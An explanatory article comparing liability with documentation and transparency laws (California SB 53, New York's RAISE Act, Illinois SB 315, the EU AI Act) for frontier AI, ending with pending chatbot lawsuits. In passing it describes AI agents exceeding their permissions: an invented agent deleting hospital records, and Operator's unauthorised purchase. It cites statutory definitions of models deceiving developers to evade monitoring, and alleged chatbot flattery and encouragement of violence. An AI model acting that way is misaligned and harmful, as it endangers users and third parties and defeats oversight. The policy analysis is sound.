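# Regulating Frontier AI: Liability Compared with Documentation and Transparency Rules

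## What is the difference between regulating by liability and regulating by documentation?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models write software and answer questions on almost any subject, and a growing number work as agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. These models can do harm by malfunctioning or by helping someone who intends harm.

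A government that wants developers to take care can use liability or documentation rules. Liability is a legal duty to compensate people for harm one has caused, which injured people enforce by bringing a claim afterward. Documentation rules (here including transparency and corporate-governance rules) are duties to write, publish, report, audit or assign responsibility, and they apply whether or not anyone is harmed. A typical example is a duty to publish a safety framework, which is the developer's plan for testing its models for severe risks and responding to what it finds.

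The word "regulation" often covers both documentation rules and safety standards, which are different instruments. A safety standard prescribes the precautions a developer must take, such as running a test or not releasing a model that fails one. A developer that ran no test could satisfy a pure record-keeping rule by accurately recording that fact, but it would still violate a safety standard that required the test.

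### Plans, precautions and outcomes

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A rule can govern the firm's actions by requiring a particular technology or procedure, or govern outcomes, for example by setting a maximum level of pollution. It can also intervene at the planning stage by requiring the firm to analyse its own hazards and choose its own controls, and often to keep records of this work. Safety standards govern actions or outcomes, while most documentation rules for AI apply at the planning stage. Pure disclosure duties are harder to classify. Coglianese and Lazer count them as an elementary form of planning-stage rule if the purpose is to make managers more aware of the harm their firm does, but treat disclosure as a goal in its own right if the purpose is to inform the public.

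An example from food safety illustrates the distinction. US meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which misses most microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring each plant to chart its process, find the points where it can remove or reduce contamination, set its own limit for each point, list its checks and corrective steps, and keep records. No official has to approve the plan in advance, but inspectors may read it and the records later. By contrast, a rule that set one cooking temperature for every plant would be a safety standard.

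According to Coglianese and Lazer, the advantage of the planning approach is that the people who know most about the risks make the decisions. But those people may write an undemanding plan. Some statutes also penalise a firm for departing from its own plan. This constrains the firm's conduct, but the firm writes the constraint itself, and a vague plan is hard to breach.

The classic economic comparison of liability with regulation comes from Steven Shavell, and it concerns safety standards. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, "regulation" means a level of care that a party must reach before it may engage in the activity. A companion paper, Shavell (1983), *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations for choosing between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether they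 would face a suit, and what each system costs to run.

Shavell's results on regulation do not automatically carry over to documentation rules. He finds that regulation does better than liability when injurers are unlikely to be sued or too poor to pay, because a standard forces a firm to take precautions whatever it expects to owe. A duty to keep documents forces no precaution, so a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe might file perfect paperwork and test no more than before, unless publicity or its own records embarrass it into doing better. Shavell's regulator also errs by setting one standard for firms whose risks differ, but a documentation rule that lets each firm write its own plan avoids much of that error.

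### What a plaintiff must prove

Liability for accidents falls mostly under tort law, which judges in the United States have developed case by case and state by state. Its default form is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove four things.

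- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care. For bodily injury and property damage this is usually easy, because, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain, everyone owes such care to anyone whom their activities foreseeably endanger. For purely financial or emotional loss the duty exists only in narrow circumstances.
- **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. The considerations that AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* lists are the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the potential harm and the burden of adequate safeguards.
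- **Causation.** It is not enough that the defendant was careless and also caused the injury. The carelessness itself must have caused it.
- **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered a loss of a kind for which the law gives compensation.

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. The claimant must still prove causation and damage, but not breach. The oldest examples are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in a populated area. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) defines strict liability as covering unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people exercise reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but note that courts are generally reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities.

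Product liability, which holds manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, falls between the two. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of US law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a crack in one bottle from a sound batch, and the maker is liable for it however careful it was.

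In most states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Some courts ask instead whether the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. A failure to warn is a defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. People often call these rules "strict" liability. Ramakrishnan considers the label misleading because weighing risks against alternative designs or warnings is very close to asking whether the maker was negligent. Whether an AI model counts as a product is unsettled.

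### Who acts, and who gets the money

A plaintiff who wins receives damages, which normally depend on the size of the loss, with nothing owed if there was no harm. Courts can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. A rule-breaker pays a civil penalty to the state, and the amount does not depend on any victim's loss. A company can therefore owe a penalty when nobody was hurt, and after a disaster it can owe the same modest penalty that it would have owed without one.

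The two approaches also differ in who enforces them. An injured person decides whether to bring a tort suit, pays for it (or finds a lawyer who will work for a share of the award) and can drop it in exchange for a settlement. Documentation rules are usually enforced by an agency or an attorney general, whose capacity to act is limited by staff and information. Legislatures can also let individuals enforce a statute by including a private right of action, which is the power to sue over a breach of that statute. California did so in 2025 for certain injuries from companion chatbots.

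Lawsuits produce documents too. In discovery, a stage before trial, each side must hand over relevant internal documents, including emails and test results that no rule required anyone to publish. But discovery happens only after someone has sued and covers only what the company wrote down and kept, while a documentation rule requires the company to create the record before any lawsuit.

### A skipped test and a hospital's records

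The following case is invented, but smaller incidents like it have happened. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his authorisation, despite safeguards against such purchases (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*).

Suppose a frontier developer builds an agent to manage computer storage. Its engineers have a three-week test that shows whether the agent deletes files it has no permission to delete. With the launch date close, a manager skips the test. Four months later, a hospital asks the agent to clear out duplicate files, and the agent erases patient records along with their backups. The hospital spends $8 million rebuilding the records it can. A patient whose lost record listed a drug allergy receives that drug and is badly hurt.

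Documentation rules require the developer to write and publish a safety framework, put someone in charge of it and keep records of its tests, even if no harm has occurred. Whether skipping a safety test breaks the law depends on the framework. If the developer promised to run that test before every release, and the statute penalises broken promises, releasing the model without it is a breach from launch day. If the developer promised only "appropriate testing", there may be no breach.

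The developer must report the accident if the statute's definition of an incident covers a hospital's lost files. It must also answer the regulator's requests for records. The regulator can seek a civil penalty for the broken promise or for a late or false report, but the money goes to the state, and the hospital and the patient receive none of it.

If a safety standard required the deletion test, skipping the test would be unlawful whatever the framework said, and a regulator who knew it had been skipped might be able to stop the launch. The hospital would still need another way to recover its $8 million.

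Under liability, the developer files nothing before launch and has a reason to test only to the extent that it fears paying damages later. After the records are erased, the hospital and the patient each bring a claim. The duty of care clearly covers the patient's bodily injury. The hospital's claim is less certain, because a court might treat erased data as either damaged property or a purely financial loss, and because its contract with the developer may limit what it can claim. Courts have settled few such points for AI. When the American Law Institute announced a project on the subject in 2024, Mark Geistfeld, one of the project's drafters, said there was not yet enough case law to restate, according to the press release reproduced in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

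The plaintiffs may obtain the manager's email through discovery, which would help them prove breach. Causation is harder to prove because they must show that the test would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the agent back. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that claims against AI developers will often fail on causation because the models are so opaque, and that strict liability is the remedy.

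Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation when the defendant was plainly careless. He cites a case in which a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor who had been missing for perhaps five hours. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved the sailor, yet the appeals court made the defendant pay in full. Ramakrishnan seems right about the general tendency, but it is hard for a plaintiff deciding whether to sue to predict whether a court will be this lenient.

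The hospital also shares the fault if it gave the agent access to its backups against advice. Haykel counts four states, plus the District of Columbia, where a plaintiff who is even one percent at fault recovers nothing. Another twelve states reduce the award in proportion to the plaintiff's fault, and 33 do the same but award nothing once the plaintiff's share reaches about half.

Under strict liability, the plaintiffs would need to show only that the agent caused their losses, so the skipped test would be irrelevant. Under product liability, the test would matter indirectly, because the claim depends more on the finished product than on the procedure used to develop it. The hospital would argue that the agent should have had a safer design, perhaps one that asks a human to confirm any mass deletion, or that it lacked a warning about backups.

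Small changes to the facts can lead to different outcomes under the two regimes. The table applies to cases where the documentation statute penalises a developer for departing from its own framework, and where the agent is at least one cause of any loss.

| Facts | Documentation rules | Safety standard requiring the test | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer promised the test and skipped it; no accident | Civil penalty possible | Civil penalty possible | No damages | No damages |
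| Developer never promised the test and skipped it; records lost | No penalty for skipping | Civil penalty possible | Damages, if reasonable care required the test and it would have prevented the loss | Damages |
| Developer ran the test and the agent passed; records lost anyway | No penalty | No penalty | No damages, absent other carelessness | Damages |

In practice, regimes combine regulation with liability, as van der Merwe and colleagues note of civil aviation, nuclear power, driving and food production. In a mixed regime, the hospital's lawyer could show the jury the published framework, including its promise of a deletion test. Courts often treat breach of a statute as strong evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to protect victims from that sort of harm, and they give similar weight to a failure to follow industry safety practice.

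Haykel adds that published safety practices would help courts work out what reasonable care means for AI, which is difficult while the industry has few agreed standards. A developer can also cite its compliance with the rules in its defense, but by default compliance counts only as evidence of care. A legislature can make compliance a safe harbor, which protects companies that meet stated conditions from some or all liability.

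## What do the documentation and transparency laws require?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US law on frontier AI safety. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law. That bill covered models costing more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to take reasonable care to keep them from causing catastrophic harm. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's disclosure duties in a new form but contains no general duty of reasonable care.

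According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), a paper from the technology trade association CCIA, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it was too broad and not appropriately based on risk. This can't be the whole explanation, because SB 53 also selects developers by the size of their models rather than by how people use them. The two bills differ more in what they require of developers.

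New York followed a similar path. The legislature's first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was mostly about transparency, but MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* notes that it would also have barred developers from releasing models they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, brought New York "neatly into alignment with California".

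The bar on release was removed, but the statement of intent in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still partly reflects the older approach. It states that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but it creates no enforceable duty.

### The case for transparency

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice in the same month as the veto. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill. They argued that developers hold most of the information about what their models can do, and that governments need that information before they can write good rules. If legislators know what precautions companies already take, they can judge whether to require more. Regulators can also use disclosures to decide which companies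 deserve their limited attention.

The group cited low scores in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates major developers on what they make public. The 14 companies averaged 47% for disclosure about risks, 31% about mitigations and 15% about the effects of their models once in use.

Bommasani and colleagues draw their main historical warning from the tobacco industry. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies told the public that the science was uncertain. Lawsuits eventually made the evidence public, and a 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that earlier disclosure would have helped smokers and would also have helped the companies by sparing them lawsuits.

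The example also supports liability, because the documents came out through lawsuits. A company willing to mislead its customers might mislead a regulator too. The group's answer is a "trust but verify" approach, in which outside evaluators and whistleblowers check developers' claims.

Some scholars object that a focus on disclosure leads to "transparency washing", in which companies publish more and change nothing. Bommasani and colleagues reply that disclosure to the public, not only to officials, lets journalists, academics and civil society put pressure on companies. They add that governments should have a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose and acting on it. They concede that transparency alone does not remedy any harm.

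Illinois will require its agency to publish a yearly report recommending changes to the law, starting in 2029, but no state has committed to a particular response to an alarming disclosure. Still, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that an earlier report's emphasis on transparency encouraged Senator Scott Wiener to rewrite SB 53 around transparency in July 2025.

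### Which companies are covered

All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They impose their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models pass the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 to pass it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws apply to any such developer whose models users in the state can access, wherever the company is based.

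These thresholds depart from the expert advice. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against generic measures of company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and possibly dangerous models. They also thought training compute should serve at most as a first filter, because developers increasingly improve results by using more computing power when the model runs. Requiring both high compute and high revenue spares start-ups the paperwork, but it also means a company with a very capable model and little revenue doesn't have to publish a framework.

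### What developers must publish

The third state law, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), was enacted in July 2026. Its text is based largely on California's, so it is a good guide to how these statutes work.

From 2028, a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters, including:

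- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the precautions it takes when a model reaches one;
- its use of outside assessors;
- the security of its model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and which a thief could copy;
- risks from models that the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.

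The statute sets no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model. A developer could describe a very permissive approach to each of the ten matters and still have a complete framework.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give a contact channel, the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A "system card", the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information.

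Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits all these duties. In Illinois, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

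The hospital in the earlier example would get little help from this law. Its $8 million loss is far below the threshold, so the developer could leave accidental deletion of files out of its framework. The developer could then skip the deletion test without breaking any promise it had made.

### What developers must tell the government

Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state. In Illinois, the term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone has been hurt.

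The patient who received the wrong drug might count as a victim of "loss of control", but the act doesn't define the phrase, and the developer could argue that an agent using deletion powers the hospital gave it was never out of control.

Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have enough facts to reasonably believe it has occurred. New York has the same deadline, while California allows 15 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The initial report can be short. Illinois asks for the date, why the incident qualifies and a plain statement of what happened.

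Large developers in Illinois must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public will see only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, in the yearly report. This secrecy is reasonable because an incident report might describe a weakness that others could exploit. But it weakens the reply to the charge of transparency washing, because journalists and academics can't put pressure on a company over an incident they never hear about.

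### Audits and whistleblowers

Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but it may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

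The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the statute's duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor is not required to judge whether the framework is good or the model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework and excellent records could pass.

It is also unclear what standard auditors will apply. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but people who commented on a draft of the California Report pointed out that the field lacks evaluation standards and that its evaluators are still inexperienced. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and would have let the public report auditors' misconduct.

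The Illinois General Assembly barred developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the authorities or to a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

This closes a gap that Bommasani and colleagues had identified. Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, and releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy was often legal. A large developer now breaks the law if it departs from its framework, so an employee who reports the departure is protected, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. California's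 act protects whistleblowers, but none of the ten sections of New York's amended article deals with them.

### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act mostly sorts uses of AI by risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, but it has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, companies that put such models on the European market have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

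Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if it used more than 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of the American threshold. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the EU regulator can also consider other measures, such as the number of registered users, and that a scientific panel can alert it to models that the thresholds miss. This makes the European rules easier to adapt than the American ones.

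Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The duty to mitigate risks goes beyond documentation and is closer to a safety standard.

The details are in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk agree to write a safety framework, to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. So even in Europe, each company sets much of its own standard, but a regulator can tell it that its mitigation is inadequate.

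The table compares the duties on the largest developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
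| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office, under the Code |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
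| Can injured people sue under the act? | No | No | No | No |

Despite the last row, injured people may still have a claim. The Illinois act creates no private right of action, but it leaves existing rights and remedies untouched, so the hospital could still sue for negligence.

### Binding a company to a plan it can rewrite

Illinois penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The developer may change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

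Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model that fails a certain test for help with biological weapons, and a new model fails the test a week before launch. Releasing the model anyway would be a violation. But on the face of the statute, the company could lawfully delete the promise, release the model, and publish the amended framework with its reasons three weeks later. No official has to approve the change or accept the reasons, and the company does not have to tell the public before the release. In the meantime, the company would have to be careful what it said, because the act also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework.

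Companies do retreat from their promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception applies when the race is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is likely to be greatest. If the old pledge had been part of a framework under the Illinois act, Anthropic could still have dropped it by publishing the change and giving its reasons.

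There are good reasons to let companies revise their plans. Tests go out of date quickly, and companies would make fewer promises if they could never withdraw them. The penalty for violating a framework already gives lawyers a reason to prefer "we will consider" to "we will", and the law does not require a company to put its most ambitious promises in the binding document.

The law mainly prevents developers from weakening their frameworks without telling anyone. Employees, customers and legislators can compare the old version with the new one and read the stated reason for the change. A plaintiff could also use a deleted promise to show that the developer knew about a precaution and once thought it practical. These pressures depend on someone paying attention, and they are weaker if all the leading companies loosen their frameworks together.

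### How large the penalties are

The highest penalty in any of the three states is $3 million, for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. The cap for a first violation is $1 million. For a company that just qualifies as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, these penalties are 0.6% and 0.2% of that revenue.

The leading developers are much bigger. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of $20 billion, and the highest state penalty, $3 million, is 0.015%. The AI Act's 3% ceiling would be $600 million, 200 times the state maximum.

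The Illinois cap applies to each violation, but the act doesn't explain how to count violations. A developer that ignored its framework for six months might have committed one violation or many, so it could owe more than the cap for a single violation. The Illinois attorney general can seek these penalties only from large developers. Other frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty section doesn't mention smaller developers.

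The state penalties are too small to deter, on their own, a developer that expects to gain substantially from an earlier launch. If the state laws change behavior, they will do so mainly through embarrassment, the risk of losing customers and the use of the documents in lawsuits. The European fines are large enough to matter by themselves if the Commission is willing to impose them.

### Whether companies now disclose more

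Published safety frameworks have become the usual approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around them, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the state requirements could become a national standard in practice.

There is less evidence that the public is better informed. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in the 2025 edition. Part of the fall may reflect changes in the index, which added new questions and assessed some companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. The 2025 edition was finished before SB 53 took effect, so its scores can't show what the law has achieved. But they suggest that voluntary disclosure was not improving on its own, which supports the case for making it compulsory.

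The index measures how much companies publish, so a company can score well by fully describing poor precautions. Someone has to inspect a company internally to find out whether it keeps the commitments in its framework. The first U.S. auditors with a legal mandate to do this will start work in Illinois in 2028.

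## When can a frontier AI developer be sued under existing US law?

Injured people can sue a frontier AI developer under existing tort law. Since October 2024, users and bereaved families have filed such suits over harm they blame on chatbots, and dozens of these suits are against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

The rulings so far come from the early stages of these cases. A developer usually begins with a motion to dismiss. In deciding it, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers only whether the law would then offer a remedy. A plaintiff who survives the motion hasn't proved anything yet but can proceed to discovery, which gives the developer more reason to settle.

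### Products and services

*Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, from Moody's, describes Garcia v. Character Technologies as the first suit to allege bodily injury from an AI chatbot. A mother sued Character Technologies and Google in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had used Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

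The defendants argued that the app is a service. Product liability covers only products, so people harmed by a service usually have to prove negligence. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the product liability claims go ahead. As Moody's explains, she pointed to alleged defects such as having no age check and no way to report problems. These are features of the app, separate from the ideas in the chatbot's messages.

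Lawyers disagree about how much this ruling resolved. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reads it as holding that the app was a product for claims of this kind, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question is still open. UIC's reading seems to describe better what Conway decided on the motion. But one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the parties settled before she reached the merits.

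Conway's distinction is also harder to apply to some of the claims against OpenAI. Plaintiffs call the chatbot's tendency to flatter users a design defect, but that tendency appears only in the words the model produces, whereas an age check has nothing to do with what it writes. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If courts agree that it is a service rather than a product, plaintiffs will lose their product-liability claims but can still allege negligence. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would define AI systems as products.

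### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment limits courts' power to award damages for speech, and Character Technologies argued that it protects chatbot messages. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by MTSU's Free Speech Center. But she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive the messages.

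AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the judge in the Character Technologies case was wrong when she declined to hold that chatbot output is speech, and the free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory. The critics are probably right that courts will have to decide the question soon, since the messages are made of words and people choose to read them. Still, a ruling that output is speech would not obviously protect a company that failed to check its users' ages.

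Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being held liable as publishers of content that someone else provided. This protection fits a social network that hosts users' posts much better than a chatbot that composes its own replies. According to the National Law Review article, the defense is highly unlikely to succeed for AI companies.

Recent social media litigation gives the best indication of how juries might treat these claims. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor and awarded millions of dollars. On 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. The judge reasoned that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment bars liability for harm caused by a platform's design rather than its content. Meta expects to win on appeal.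 Even if it loses, AI developers can argue that design and content are much harder to separate in a chatbot than on a social media platform.

### Foreseeable harm

A developer is negligent only if it failed to guard against a danger it should have foreseen. OpenAI would struggle to argue that suicide among its users was unforeseeable. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that, according to the company's own 2025 data, 0.15% of users in any given week have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that is about 1.35 million people.

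Violence against strangers raises a further problem, because the law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The main test is 41 suits over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where the attacker killed eight people. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account eight months earlier, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence. The plaintiffs allege that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

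California requires psychotherapists to act on some threats by patients, and one plaintiff argues that OpenAI had a similar duty. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It adds that none of the more than 10,000 messages on the account mentioned the school. OpenAI has also asked for the case to be heard in British Columbia, and a hearing is set for 17 December. If the judge agrees, the suits may never produce an American ruling on a developer's duty to warn.

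The plaintiff in Doe v. OpenAI has a more direct argument that OpenAI could foresee the harm, because she says she warned the company herself. She alleges that OpenAI's system flagged her former boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and that an employee restored it the next day. According to her complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), she reported him to OpenAI as her stalker that November, and OpenAI promised to act but did nothing.

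OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the chat logs (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). This interim order does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

In both cases, much of the alleged evidence of foresight comes from OpenAI's own safety reviews.

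### When the user commits the crime

A plaintiff must also show that the developer's carelessness was a sufficiently direct cause of the harm. A deliberate crime by someone else can relieve the careless party of liability. The usual exception is when the crime is the danger that the careless party should have guarded against. For example, a hotel that leaves a bedroom lock broken can be liable to a guest whom an intruder attacks.

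OpenAI relied on the general rule in October 2026, when it asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI moved to dismiss them again in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

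OpenAI's argument is strongest when a chatbot gives facts that anyone could find in a library, and weaker when the chatbot encourages an attacker or helps choose victims. One of the Florida plaintiffs alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman a shooting would draw more attention if children were involved. If she proves this, OpenAI will have difficulty describing the exchange as an ordinary request for information.

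The same issue arises in Raine v. OpenAI, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in August 2025 after his suicide. OpenAI blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, but he tried to get around its safeguards. His parents can answer that a maker should expect some users to try this. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" during long conversations.

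One federal ruling suggests that courts will examine harm to users and harm to other people separately. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his paranoid delusions. Their estates sued OpenAI separately. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let both suits continue because the causes of the two deaths might raise different questions, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

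### Financial loss and user terms

The limit on recovery for purely financial loss matters most when an accident affects many people. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes in 2015, local businesses sued over lost sales. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that they could not recover in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. By the same reasoning, if an AI agent's cyberattack shut down a payments network, shops could lose billions of dollars and most of them might have no negligence claim.

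Some states also restrict claims for psychological harm. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York requires physical injury for product liability, according to Mondaq's article on generative AI companies. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works suffered psychosis after months of using ChatGPT, according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). They sued in California, where the New York rule does not apply, but the rule could defeat similar suits filed in New York.

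Companies' user terms often include an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Such a clause could keep an injured user's claim from reaching a jury. But minors can often cancel their contracts, and states differ on whether a dead user's agreement binds the family.

Courts have given little guidance on this point. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a judge would not let Microsoft force ChatGPT users into arbitration, but those users alleged anticompetitive conduct, not injury. Arbitration terms should not block suits by people who never accepted them or by a state attorney general.

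### Where the main cases stand

By early December 2026, none of the cases in the table had produced a verdict, and no court had found any of the allegations true.

| Case | Main claims | Stage | Decisions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
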